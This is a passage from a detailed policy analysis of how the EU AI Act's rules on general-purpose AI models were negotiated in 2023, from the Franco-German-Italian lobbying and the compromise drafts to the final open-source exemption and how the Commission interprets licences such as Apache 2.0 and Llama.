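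In a letter to the German government on 28 November, which Bareis quotes, AI experts warned that if the law dropped foundation models, a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". This warning adds little to the argument about risk, but the German government had reason to care about the EU's reputation as a regulator.

### Would tiers cost small firms their customers' trust?

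Reuters reported another argument against tiers, which is not in the joint paper. If the strict rules applied only to the largest providers, most of them American, customers might trust the smaller European providers less and buy less from them. According to Euronews, the three governments therefore wanted the same rules for all providers.

Reuters mistakenly attributed the plan to bind only the major providers to Parliament's June position, but its Article 28b applied to every foundation model. The trust argument makes sense only as an objection to the Spanish tiers.

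The argument also holds only if customers care about regulation. There is a little evidence that they did. Andrulis told the Bundestag in May 2023 that customers were already raising the future rules in contract negotiations, although he mentioned this as a burden. But if customers value compliance, a small company can follow the strict rules by choice and advertise that it does. Mistral later did something like this when it signed the Code of Practice. A voluntary promise is less reliable than a legal duty, since the company can withdraw it, but the law could also have let small providers opt into the strict tier.

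The governments' proposed code would not have created much trust either, because customers have little reason to rely on a code without sanctions and the largest American providers would have escaped outside testing like everyone else. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, took the opposite view of tiers. Stanford CRFM quotes her as saying that they would allow competitors to the major AI companies to emerge "without onerous restrictions".

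Supporters of the joint paper also had to reconcile this argument with their claim that strict rules would ruin small companies. If that were true, an exemption would have greatly helped European firms, and the loss of trust would have to outweigh that benefit. Reuters reported no evidence that it would.

### Would rules kill a European competitor?

France and Germany argued that companies such as Mistral would suffer under the proposed rules, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Cédric O claimed that the Act could kill Mistral, Euractiv reported.

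The argument rests on fixed costs. A risk assessment costs roughly the same whether a company has 22 employees, as Mistral did while lobbying in 2023, or several thousand. Andrulis told the Bundestag that Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million, about a thousandth of what OpenAI had. He also expected vague legal terms to be expensive, because nobody would know what they meant until the EU's Court of Justice ruled on them years later, and customers and investors would hold back in the meantime.

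Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). She was right that a rule can protect people without stopping innovation, but that does not establish what Article 28b would have cost a company with 22 employees.

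On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a proposed compromise with two tiers. In the generic tier, commercial or well-resourced providers would register each foundation model and publish a transparency report. In the high-impact tier, they would also test their models adversarially, give independent auditors access, secure model weights against theft and report harmful incidents. Students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups with few resources would be exempt.

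The Stanford researchers based the high-impact tier on a model's effect on society. They suggested measuring this by, for example, the number of paying customers or of applications built on the model, and leaving the threshold to the AI Office.

They then estimated the cost of each item in the generic report. They rated 13 of the 16 items as minimal, including computation, model size, evaluations and intended uses, because a developer would already have this information. The other three would involve some cost. These were the data sources, the summary of the data, and the risks and the steps taken against them. They asked companies that complained about the burden to name the especially expensive items.

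The researchers acknowledged one large gap in their estimate. It leaves out legal fees, the cost Andrulis complained about most. Listing data sources takes little time, but deciding what to disclose when a copyright holder might sue requires expensive legal advice. The researchers also did not estimate costs for the high-impact tier, though they expected them to be small compared with the cost of building such models.

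Another study, cited by Verfassungsblog, estimated compliance at about 1% of total development costs for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of the models behind the first ChatGPT. If so, the rules would not have put a company that could afford to train such a model out of business. The share would be higher for smaller models, because fixed compliance costs stay the same regardless of model size.

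Both estimates assume narrower or clearer duties than those in Article 28b. They are good evidence that a European company could have survived the documentation duties in the Spanish draft, but weaker evidence about Parliament's original text. By the time of the joint paper, however, Parliament had moved from that text to the tiers.

### Mixtral and the companies' own verdicts

Within days of the political deal in December 2023, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a model that anyone could download under an open-source licence. It combines eight "expert" networks and uses only some of them for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run. According to Verfassungsblog, it matched or beat GPT-3.5, the much larger model behind the first ChatGPT, on many benchmarks.

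The deal did not deter Mistral from releasing its model openly, but the release is not evidence that the company could operate under the rules, because none of them applied yet. Hacker believed that only GPT-4 and perhaps a few other models had crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk tier.

He also saw Mixtral as a warning that a threshold based on computation would miss capable models if small models could catch up with larger ones. He wanted to prohibit fully open releases of models that were trained with at least 10^23 FLOP or performed at least as well as GPT-3.5, at least until engineers understood how to build safety features into them. Such a rule could have stopped Mixtral's release, so Mistral had some reason to fear what lawmakers might adopt.

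The companies were fairly content with the result. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable", Corporate Europe Observatory reports. Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise but complained that many legal terms remained undefined. In January 2024 Andrulis said that the Act was "not horrible" and earlier drafts "much worse", though he still expected hefty compliance costs, according to Clark (2024), in *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*. These remarks could mean that lobbying had saved the companies from something worse, or that the companies had exaggerated the danger.

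Aleph Alpha later gave up developing frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, and moved to AI products for businesses, partly by adapting other companies' models (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*). The company directory Europe Alternatives dates the change to September 2024 (*Aleph Alpha*). The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025.

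Fear of future rules could still have played a part, as Andrulis had warned. But well-financed start-ups in Britain, outside the EU, also struggled or stopped making major models, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). That suggests fear of EU rules was not the main difficulty.

By May 2026 Mistral had grown to 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion, Mensch told the French inquiry. He still listed heavier regulation among Europe's disadvantages, alongside a fragmented market (Assemblée nationale). A year earlier he had called the Act premature and too focused on technology, but workable and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025). The law that negotiators adopted therefore did not put Mistral out of business, though nobody can observe what would have happened under Article 28b.

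### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. According to TIME, Mistral would offer its models to Microsoft's customers in return for access to Microsoft's computing resources. Microsoft also invested €15 million. The deal embarrassed the governments that had presented Mistral as Europe's alternative to American companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Green members of the European Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The Commission announced it would also look into whether the partnership broke EU competition rules.

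The journalist Luca Bertuzzi had asked whether Microsoft and Mistral were already planning their deal during the negotiations on the AI Act. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, partly answered this in June 2024, when he said that the talks had taken "some months of work". The talks overlapped with Mistral's lobbying against the rules, according to Bertuzzi's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024).

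The overlap between Mistral's lobbying and its negotiations with Microsoft does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying, and some evidence suggests it did not. In its recommendations for the 2023 negotiations, Microsoft had welcomed Parliament's more targeted rules for foundation models, which Mistral opposed. Mistral also had sufficient motive of its own to lobby. But the members of Parliament had a legitimate complaint, because officials who heard Mistral argue for European independence would have wanted to know that it was negotiating with Microsoft.

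The partnership damaged the sovereignty argument more than the argument about costs. *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, published by the French international affairs institute IRIS, said the partnership buried, for the time being, the dream of an independent open-source AI in Europe. It blamed limited funding and market opportunities, which it said push successful European start-ups towards the American giants. O, no longer speaking for Mistral, similarly told the inquiry under oath in May 2026 that funding was the first problem for European AI companies, according to the Assemblée nationale.

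## The compromise texts, from 19 November to the December deal

On 19 November 2023, one day after Reuters reported on the joint paper, the Commission circulated a compromise on foundation models. Negotiators rewrote it several times over the next three weeks, and the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models developed from it. Comparing the versions shows what each side gained, and when.

### The Commission's text of 19 November

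The Commission dropped the term "foundation model" and, according to DLA Piper, used "general-purpose AI models" and "general-purpose AI systems" instead. The enacted law kept both terms. Taylor Wessing (2023), another law firm, thought the new terms covered the same things as the old ones. The change may still have made the text easier for the three governments to accept, since they had already agreed to rules for general-purpose AI systems.

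The Commission kept two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it in a model card, as the joint paper had proposed. Providers of models with systemic risk would have further monitoring duties, and the Commission would at first identify these models by the computation used to train them. Taylor Wessing noted that the text did not mention sanctions. Neither firm reports a special rule for open models.

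The Commission also introduced codes of practice, which neither Parliament nor the Council had included in its position. DLA Piper treats them as a response to the joint paper. The three governments wanted a code to replace legal duties on foundation models, but the Commission's text put the duties in the law and let providers follow a non-binding code to show that they complied.

Negotiators discussed the text on 21 November and used it as the basis for further talks. DLA Piper reports that three days later, members of Parliament circulated a working document in which they accepted codes of practice, provided that the codes supplemented transparency rules for all foundation models and that small companies, civil society and academics drafted them.

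Another technical meeting failed on 27 November. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament's negotiators by then wanted all providers to have basic duties, such as supplying technical information. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to follow binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and meet standards for reducing the models' environmental impact. The AI Office might examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

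### The presidency's note to ambassadors

The next day, the presidency asked the governments to accept binding duties after all. It had consulted them between 9 and 23 November through working-party meetings and questionnaires, according to an earlier note from the Council of the European Union (2023). It had probably held back on 27 November because the ambassadors would not discuss its new mandate until 1 December.

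The note, document 16097/23, is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency assured the governments that it contained "only very limited obligations". But the annex had complete articles, including three ways for a model to enter the upper tier:

- The model had "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models. The law would presume this above 10^26 FLOP.
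- The model had a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. The law would presume this once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.
- The AI Office decided that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

Probably no model on the market in November 2023 had used 10^26 FLOP in training, so in practice the number of business users would have mattered more. This was bad for European start-ups, because a small model that sold well could have entered the tier while a much more capable American model with fewer business customers stayed out. The text was also inconsistent, because the annex defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities and then included models that had only wide reach.

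A provider whose model met either presumption would have two weeks to notify the Commission. It could argue that its model exceptionally posed no systemic risk, but would have to prove this. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, which lets companies contest their designation in a similar way. The paper suggests that negotiators included this right because nobody knew much about the systemic risks of such models.

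All providers would have to evaluate their models with standard methods, keep technical documentation, and inform the firms that built on their models. They would also have to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of their training data, and mark their models' output so that software could recognise it as artificial. The joint paper had not covered copyright, and six technology and industry associations had just objected to additional copyright rules in a letter to the negotiators, as Agence Europe reports.

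Providers in the upper tier would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks, and help the Commission with the codes. They would not have to attack their own models to find weaknesses, and those that did would only have to describe the work in their documentation. The text dropped the audits included in the presidency's draft of 5 November.

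The presidency was stricter about general-purpose systems. Under the Council's 2022 position, a company could avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Under a recital announced in a footnote in the new annex, such a company would be expected to block these uses by technical means, for example by making the system refuse certain prompts.

Codes of practice were more powerful in this version than in any other. A provider that followed a code approved by the Commission would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume it complied unless they could prove otherwise. A provider that stayed out of the code could show compliance in other ways, including by following "relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". A company could perhaps have relied on the G7's code of conduct, as the three governments had wanted.

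The annex had no clause on open models, but the presidency asked the ambassadors whether they could accept an exemption from the Act for open-source models without systemic risk. In October it had proposed abolishing the exemptions for open-source models, so it reversed its position in about five weeks. The joint paper contained no request for this exemption, and the presidency gave no reason for the change.

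France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach on the eve of the ambassadors' meeting, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

### The draft of 6 December

The final trilogue began on 6 December. A draft from that day, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, differed from the presidency's note in several ways that favoured Parliament.

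The compute threshold for the presumption was now 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of its previous level. Reach alone no longer put a model into the upper tier. The threshold of 10,000 business users moved to an annex of factors for the AI Office to consider when designating individual models. The annex also contained all four criteria that Parliament's rapporteurs had proposed on 8 November.

The negotiators also moved model evaluation from the duties for all providers to the upper tier. Providers in that tier would also have to "conduct and document adversarial testing" and report their models' energy consumption, but they would not have to hire outside testers. The requirement to mark AI-generated content moved to the Act's transparency rules.

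The presidency's note let the Commission change the thresholds through implementing acts, which a committee of member states supervises, and the presidency had told the ambassadors that it would insist on this. The draft of 6 December provided for delegated acts instead. Parliament can veto a delegated act, so it would have some control over which models entered the upper tier. It had already succeeded in getting the criteria into the law itself, as both drafts gave a figure in FLOP.

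Codes of practice now offered companies less legal protection. Only a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a presumption of conformity. Providers could rely on a code until such a standard existed, and those that refused would need the Commission's approval for their alternative. The text no longer referred to self-regulatory instruments. If no adequate code was ready in time, the Commission could write rules itself.

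Parliament did not get the drafting process it had asked for. The AI Office could invite providers to help draw up the codes, while civil society and other interested groups "may support the process". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also questions why the negotiators wanted both codes and standards, since companies and civil society might spend a lot of effort on a code that a standard would soon replace. The objection is fair, though standards take years to write and the law needed something in the meantime.

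### Two clauses on open models

The negotiators had not yet decided how to exempt open models, so the draft contained two competing clauses.

The clause in Article 2, which sets the scope of the whole law, began "this Regulation shall not apply to AI models". It covered models under a "free and open-source licence" whose developers had published the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the exceptions that followed, the requirement to provide a summary of training data would still apply to open models, as would all the duties of the upper tier if they were in it. The copyright policy and a duty on responsibilities along the value chain were in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed.

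The alternative was a paragraph in the article on providers' duties that exempted open models from the duties in that article except "paragraph 1(e)". The draft had no paragraph 1(e). In the presidency's note of 28 November, point (e) covered the summary of training data, so the negotiators had presumably forgotten to update the reference. If so, providers of open models would have had to provide the summary but not have a copyright policy.

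The clause in Article 2 was the more generous in form. It exempted open models from the whole law and then restored a few duties, so any provision the drafters forgot to list would not apply. They left out the duty to cooperate with the Commission and the articles on classifying models and notifying the Commission. A provider could have argued that an open model had to follow the upper tier's rules but that no applicable article placed it in that tier.

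Under the enacted exemption in Article 53, by contrast, the law covers open models and releases them from only two documentation duties, so any duty the exemption doesn't mention applies to them. The enacted wording also took from the draft's alternative paragraph the requirement that the licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Article 2 had not defined an open-source licence.

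A recital in the same draft listed "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. Both apply especially to open models. The negotiators thus recognised that publishing weights could make a dangerous model more dangerous, but dealt with this only in the upper tier.

### Twenty-two hours

The trilogue ran from 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December until 1 p.m. on Thursday. In those 22 hours, the negotiators settled the rules on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe. Table.Media's *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023) reports that one participant thought no issues remained open, while another vehemently disagreed.

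The negotiators resumed talks on Friday morning, mainly on banned practices, policing and national security, and announced a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarises a report by Euractiv, which had seen a compromise document. The document kept the 10^25 threshold and the exemption for open models, with exceptions for the copyright policy, the data summary, the duties of models with systemic risk and responsibilities along the value chain. These are the four items in the Article 2 clause, including the two that had been in brackets. The negotiators had therefore almost certainly chosen the Article 2 version, and the wording that became law came later, when staff finalised the text.

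The table compares the four stages.

| | Commission, 19 November | Presidency, 28 November | Draft of 6 December | Political deal, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | General-purpose AI models, no longer "foundation models" | The same, plus general-purpose systems that can serve high-risk uses | General-purpose AI models | General-purpose AI models |
| Upper tier | Systemic risk, at first by training computation | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10,000 business users, or AI Office decision | Over 10^25 FLOP, or AI Office decision | Over 10^25 FLOP, or AI Office decision |
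| Duties for all | Model cards | Documentation, evaluation, copyright policy, data summary, marking of output | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary |
| Extra duties in the upper tier | Monitoring | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity, help with codes | Evaluation, adversarial testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity, energy reporting | As on 6 December |
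| Codes of practice | Non-binding guide to compliance | An approved code gives a presumption of conformity | Way to show compliance until a standard exists | Way to show compliance until a standard exists |
| Open models | No special rule reported | Exemption raised as a question | Outside the Act, with a short list of exceptions (alternative clause in brackets) | Outside the Act, with four exceptions |

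### Approval by the member states

The ambassadors were due to examine the deal on 15 December and approve it in January. Staff needed longer to finish the text. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that France was meanwhile considering a blocking minority over the rules on foundation models to win concessions. France would have needed allies to form one.

It did not find them, or decided not to try. The ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024 (JD Supra, *EU Unanimously Approves Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Act*). The approved text also let a provider ask the Commission to reconsider a decision to designate its model as posing systemic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

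Governments and companies shifted their reservations to the law's implementation. The German ministry responsible for the Act said it would work towards a low-bureaucracy, innovation-friendly solution, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Arthur Mensch of Mistral said the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. Alberto Di Felice of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE told IAPP that there would not be enough people, resources or standards within two years, and that many innovative products would not reach the market.

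### Who won in 2023?

Agence Europe concluded in December that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" despite the pressure from France, Germany and Italy. Corporate Europe Observatory, which was comparing the deal with something different, wrote the following March that the three countries' front had "proved largely successful".

The deal met nearly all the demands that Parliament's negotiators had set out at the failed meeting of 27 November. It set basic duties for every model and binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk. Parliament had also wanted standards for reducing models' environmental impact, but the deal required reporting of energy use instead. The Commission's description of the deal, quoted by The Next Web (2023), refers to "additional binding obligations" for very powerful models.

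The three governments had rejected tiers, opposed rules on foundation models and wanted no sanctions to apply at first. The deal included tiers, rules on models and, according to Agence Europe, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the law's obligations. It kept the codes that the governments had proposed in place of rules, but only as a way of complying with the rules.

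Corporate Europe Observatory's case looks stronger against Parliament's position of June 2023, in which Article 28b would have put the heavier duties, such as risk assessment and registration, on every provider of a foundation model. The group is right that little more than transparency rules remained for most models. In a press release of 12 March 2024, it and two other lobby watchdogs went further, claiming that general-purpose AI was "largely exempted from the rules". That is roughly correct by number of models, since the group believed that only GPT-4 had crossed the threshold. But GPT-4 was also the model that most worried supporters of regulation, and others would cross the threshold as companies trained larger models.

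The weakness in this argument is the timing. Parliament had given up most of Article 28b in October, when it accepted the Spanish tiers, before the three governments stopped the talks. Their intervention has to be measured against the presidency's draft of 5 November, and by that measure a month of brinkmanship by three of the EU's largest countries achieved only modest changes. The deal dropped the audits for the upper tier and replaced registration by providers with a list of models with systemic risk, published by the Commission. It also gave companies codes of practice that they could help to write. But the duties on evaluation and adversarial testing were at least as clear as in the draft.

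The loss of the audits was the most important of these changes. Under the deal, providers test their own models and document the results, under the AI Office's supervision. Google had opposed mandatory outside red-teaming in October, so the largest companies got something they wanted. They also benefited from a recital in the drafts of 28 November and 6 December. Under it, regulators would presume that a company had met the corresponding duties of the AI Act if it had built its model into a very large platform or search engine already regulated under the Digital Services Act, unless significant new risks appeared. Google and Meta run such services, but Mistral does not.

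Mistral and Aleph Alpha did better than their governments. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, credited "significant improvements on the finish line" to "a lot of work". He had an interest in presenting the lobbying as a success, but the final threshold and the exemption support his claim. Mistral's first model was far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and had an open-source licence. Under the December deal, the provider of such a model would have to supply a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, and meet any responsibilities that applied along the value chain.

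Agence Europe was right about the dispute that had stopped the talks. The law would regulate models, and the three governments had failed to prevent it. Corporate Europe Observatory was right that the companies behind them had little to fear from the result, though a major reason was the open-source exemption, which the joint paper had never mentioned. The training-data summary was the main issue Mensch could still contest. Parliament had proposed a recital under which a provider could list the main collections of data and describe the rest in a narrative, without technical detail. How much the summary would reveal depended on a template that the AI Office had yet to write.

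## The open-source exemption in the final law

The December deal exempted open models from the whole AI Act except for four duties. When staff finalised the text, they replaced that clause with three narrower provisions. Article 2(12) covers AI systems, Article 53(2) covers general-purpose AI models, and Article 54(6) covers the representatives that foreign providers of such models must appoint in the EU.

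### Systems, models and representatives

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone puts them on the market as high-risk systems or they fall under Article 5, which bans some practices, or Article 50, which covers chatbots and AI-generated content. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left this wording unchanged.

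These exceptions leave very little of the exemption. An open-source spam filter benefits, but it would have hardly any duties under a commercial licence either. Orrick, another law firm, concluded in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that the provision "ultimately has little practical effect", because most of the Act's duties fall on the systems it leaves out.

A developer who publishes only a model's weights cannot rely on Article 2(12), because it covers AI systems and a model is not a system. The French consultancy inno3 calls the exclusion of open systems "largely formal" because copyright duties remain, but those duties come from Article 53 and apply to models.

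Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four documentation and copyright duties, and its second paragraph exempts open-source providers from two of them. Article 54(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts them from appointing a representative. The European Commission's *Recital 89* separately covers small open-source components that are not general-purpose models, such as a free model that only recognises handwriting. Developers of these components need not help firms that use the components comply with the Act, though the recital encourages developers to publish model cards.

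The table shows what this leaves for a provider of a general-purpose model.

| Duty | Other models below the systemic-risk tier | Qualifying open-source models below the tier | All models in the tier, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
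| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office can ask to see a model's technical documentation, but the public never sees it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and must include the results of the provider's own tests. The provider must also give firms that build on the model information about its intended tasks, its technical requirements and the origin of its training data, without waiting for a request.

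The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Not having to appoint a representative may be the most valuable part of the exemption for a university group in Toronto or Seoul, which would otherwise have to find one and probably pay for the service.

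The two duties that still apply both concern training data. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the model's training data, using the AI Office's template. Both apply because, according to *Recital 104*, releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or how the developer dealt with copyright.

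Providers of open models must also still cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3). The AI Office can question them, but they do not need to have technical documentation ready.

These exemptions do not apply once a model enters the systemic-risk tier, normally by using more than 10^25 FLOP in training. Its provider must then meet the documentation duties, the representative requirement and the extra duties of Article 55. Under Recital 104, an open licence is not "a sufficient reason" to avoid these obligations.

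### The Commission's conditions

Whether a model qualifies depends on its licence, whether its provider makes money from access to it, and what the provider publishes. The Act covers these points only briefly. The European Commission (2025) explained its interpretation in guidelines published that July, shortly before the duties began to apply on 2 August. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees must be prepared to go to court.

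The licence must grant four rights:

- Access: anyone interested can obtain the model without payment. The provider may verify users for safety or security, provided that it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.
- Use: the provider does not use its intellectual property to restrict what people do with the model.
- Modification: anyone can alter the model freely.
- Distribution: anyone can pass on the model, or a modified version, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the author.

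If any of these is missing, the exemption does not apply at all. The Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence, including limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses, and imposing extra terms on companies above a certain number of users.

In one paragraph on the right of use, the Commission allows only restrictions that ensure attribution and distribution on the same or comparable terms. Four paragraphs later, it also accepts proportionate and objective terms that keep a model out of applications posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

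The second paragraph departs from the older meaning of open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, does not allow a licence to discriminate against any field of activity. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that the familiar licences cannot restrict a model's use by domain. A licence that banned use in weapons could therefore count as open-source under the Commission's rule but not under the OSI's. The Commission's rule is sensible for AI, since it would be odd to reward a developer only if it also permits dangerous uses. But the word "proportionate" leaves room for dispute about every such ban.

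Recital 103 denies the exemption to components provided "against a price or otherwise monetised", and counts technical support and other related services as monetisation. Read literally, this would catch most companies that give away a model and sell help with it. The European Commission's guidelines are more lenient, allowing optional paid support, extensions and even premium versions as long as the model itself stays free and usable. Support counts as monetisation only if the model does not work without it or users have to buy it. A provider also fails the condition if it offers the model solely through its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there.

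This reading matters a great deal to companies like Mistral, which depend on selling services around models that anyone can download. Under it, a model can keep the exemption even if the company also sells a hosted copy, as long as the weights are free to download.

The guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital lets a provider use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, while the guidelines mention only security, and only without commercial gain. Providers who ask people to register before downloading could therefore lose the exemption. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. Checking users looks permissible as a safety measure, and the policy may pass as a set of safety terms, but a lawyer could argue either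 way about whether a record of who agreed serves only "the security of the model".

Finally, the provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and use. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. Without the exemption, the provider would have had to send much of this to firms building on the model.

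### Three licences

Apache 2.0 easily meets the licence conditions. It lets anyone use, alter and distribute the work, commercially or not, without paying. People who distribute it must include the licence, keep the notices of authorship and mark the files they have changed, but they may release a modified version on different terms, including closed ones. The guidelines allow all of this. Apache 2.0 also withdraws a user's patent rights if the user sues over patents in the work. The Commission does not discuss such clauses, but it seems very unlikely to reject a standard open-source licence over one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found that 223 of the top 500 models used Apache 2.0, far more than any other licence. The provider must still meet the conditions on payment and publication, which the licence does not cover.

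Meta's Llama licences do not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms describes almost exactly the user cap in the Llama 2 licence, which requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. The cap is disqualifying even though it affects only a handful of companies, because the exemption requires a licence that grants the rights to everyone. The ban on using Llama 2's output to improve rival models is also disqualifying, because it restricts use for a commercial reason rather than for safety. Meta dropped that ban from later versions but kept the cap.

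When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it did not license the image-processing models to people living in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. People in the EU could still use products that contained those models. A licence with this exclusion cannot be "free and open-source" under the AI Act, because the Act's guidelines give country of origin as their example of unfair discrimination.

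Meta might reply that it did not place those models on the EU market, in which case it would need no exemption. That argument is also open to challenge, because the Commission counts integrating a model into an application as a way of placing it on the market. For the Llama models it does place there, Meta has to write the documentation, inform the firms that build on them and, as an American company, appoint a representative. The deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 is August 2027.

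Stefano Maffulli, then head of the OSI, had reached the same view of Llama 2 in 2023. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him saying that Meta confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions".

Research-only licences also don't qualify for the exemption. In July 2024, Mistral released Mistral Large 2 under its own research licence, which allowed people to use and modify the model for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies needed a separate licence to run it commercially on their own machines. The restriction to non-commercial use disqualifies the research licence, and offering a separate commercial licence also counts as monetisation. Mistral's first model, released under Apache 2.0, would have qualified.

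A research-only licence does not by itself put a model outside the Act, though academics sometimes assume it does. Article 2(6), in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes models only if they were developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". That depends on why the developer built the model, which the licence does not settle. Mistral, for example, offered Mistral Large 2 under a research-only licence while also selling it to businesses.

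All three tests assume that a licence for model weights works like a software licence, which is uncertain. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* notes that weights may not qualify for copyright, which protects human authorship, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no consensus on whether standard open-source licences can govern them. The Commission nevertheless defines free and open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". If a court ruled that copyright does not cover weights, restrictions like Meta's might bind only people who had agreed to them by contract. The exemption would probably still apply, because Article 53(2) depends on what the licence allows.

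### Can openness replace documentation?

The Commission's reasons for the exemption are that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already makes it transparent. *Recital 102*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, states the second point as a presumption, under which such models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency and openness".

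During the negotiations, commercial and non-profit organisations warned in a joint paper, published on the blog of the research group EleutherAI, that the proposals threatened to create "impractical barriers" for contributors to open projects. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, defends the exemption, arguing that the waived duties would be redundant or impractical for openly shared models. A developer that puts weights on a public site does not know who will download them, so it cannot send documentation to each firm that does. It can publish the information once, as the exemption requires.

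This reasoning is convincing for the information owed to firms that build on the model, but much less so for the file owed to the AI Office. Nobody can tell from the weights which data the developer used, how it trained the model or what its tests found. An official with the weights can run new tests, which is an advantage over a closed model, but cannot learn that the developer saw a problem in its own tests and released the model anyway. Lawmakers could reasonably accept this loss of information for models below the systemic-risk tier, but they should have called it a concession to open developers, because openness does not supply what the file would have contained.

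### Open-washing

A well-known criticism of the exemption appeared a few months before the Act entered into force. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) call it "open-washing" when a company advertises a model as open but withholds what others would need to check or rebuild it. They rated 40 text generators and 6 image generators as open, partial or closed on 14 features, including training data, documentation, licence and means of access. Many of the models advertised as open source were "open weight" at best, and many providers disclosed little about their data.

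The paper raises the concern that the Act would reward this. If only the licence matters, a company can publish the weights, which the paper calls the most inscrutable part of the system, under an approved licence and receive the benefits. The paper compares this to fair-trade coffee, where it says multinationals adopted the label and then weakened its standards. It also predicts heavy lobbying over the meaning of open source and the template for the training summary, both of which the law left to the AI Office.

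Some of this was overstated. The paper lists conformity assessment and human oversight among the requirements for general-purpose models that a provider might escape by being open, but in the enacted law these apply to high-risk systems, and an open licence does not remove them. The definition of open source also did not weaken as the authors feared. The paper singles out Meta as making the strongest claims to the label, but the Commission's guidelines exclude Meta's licences.

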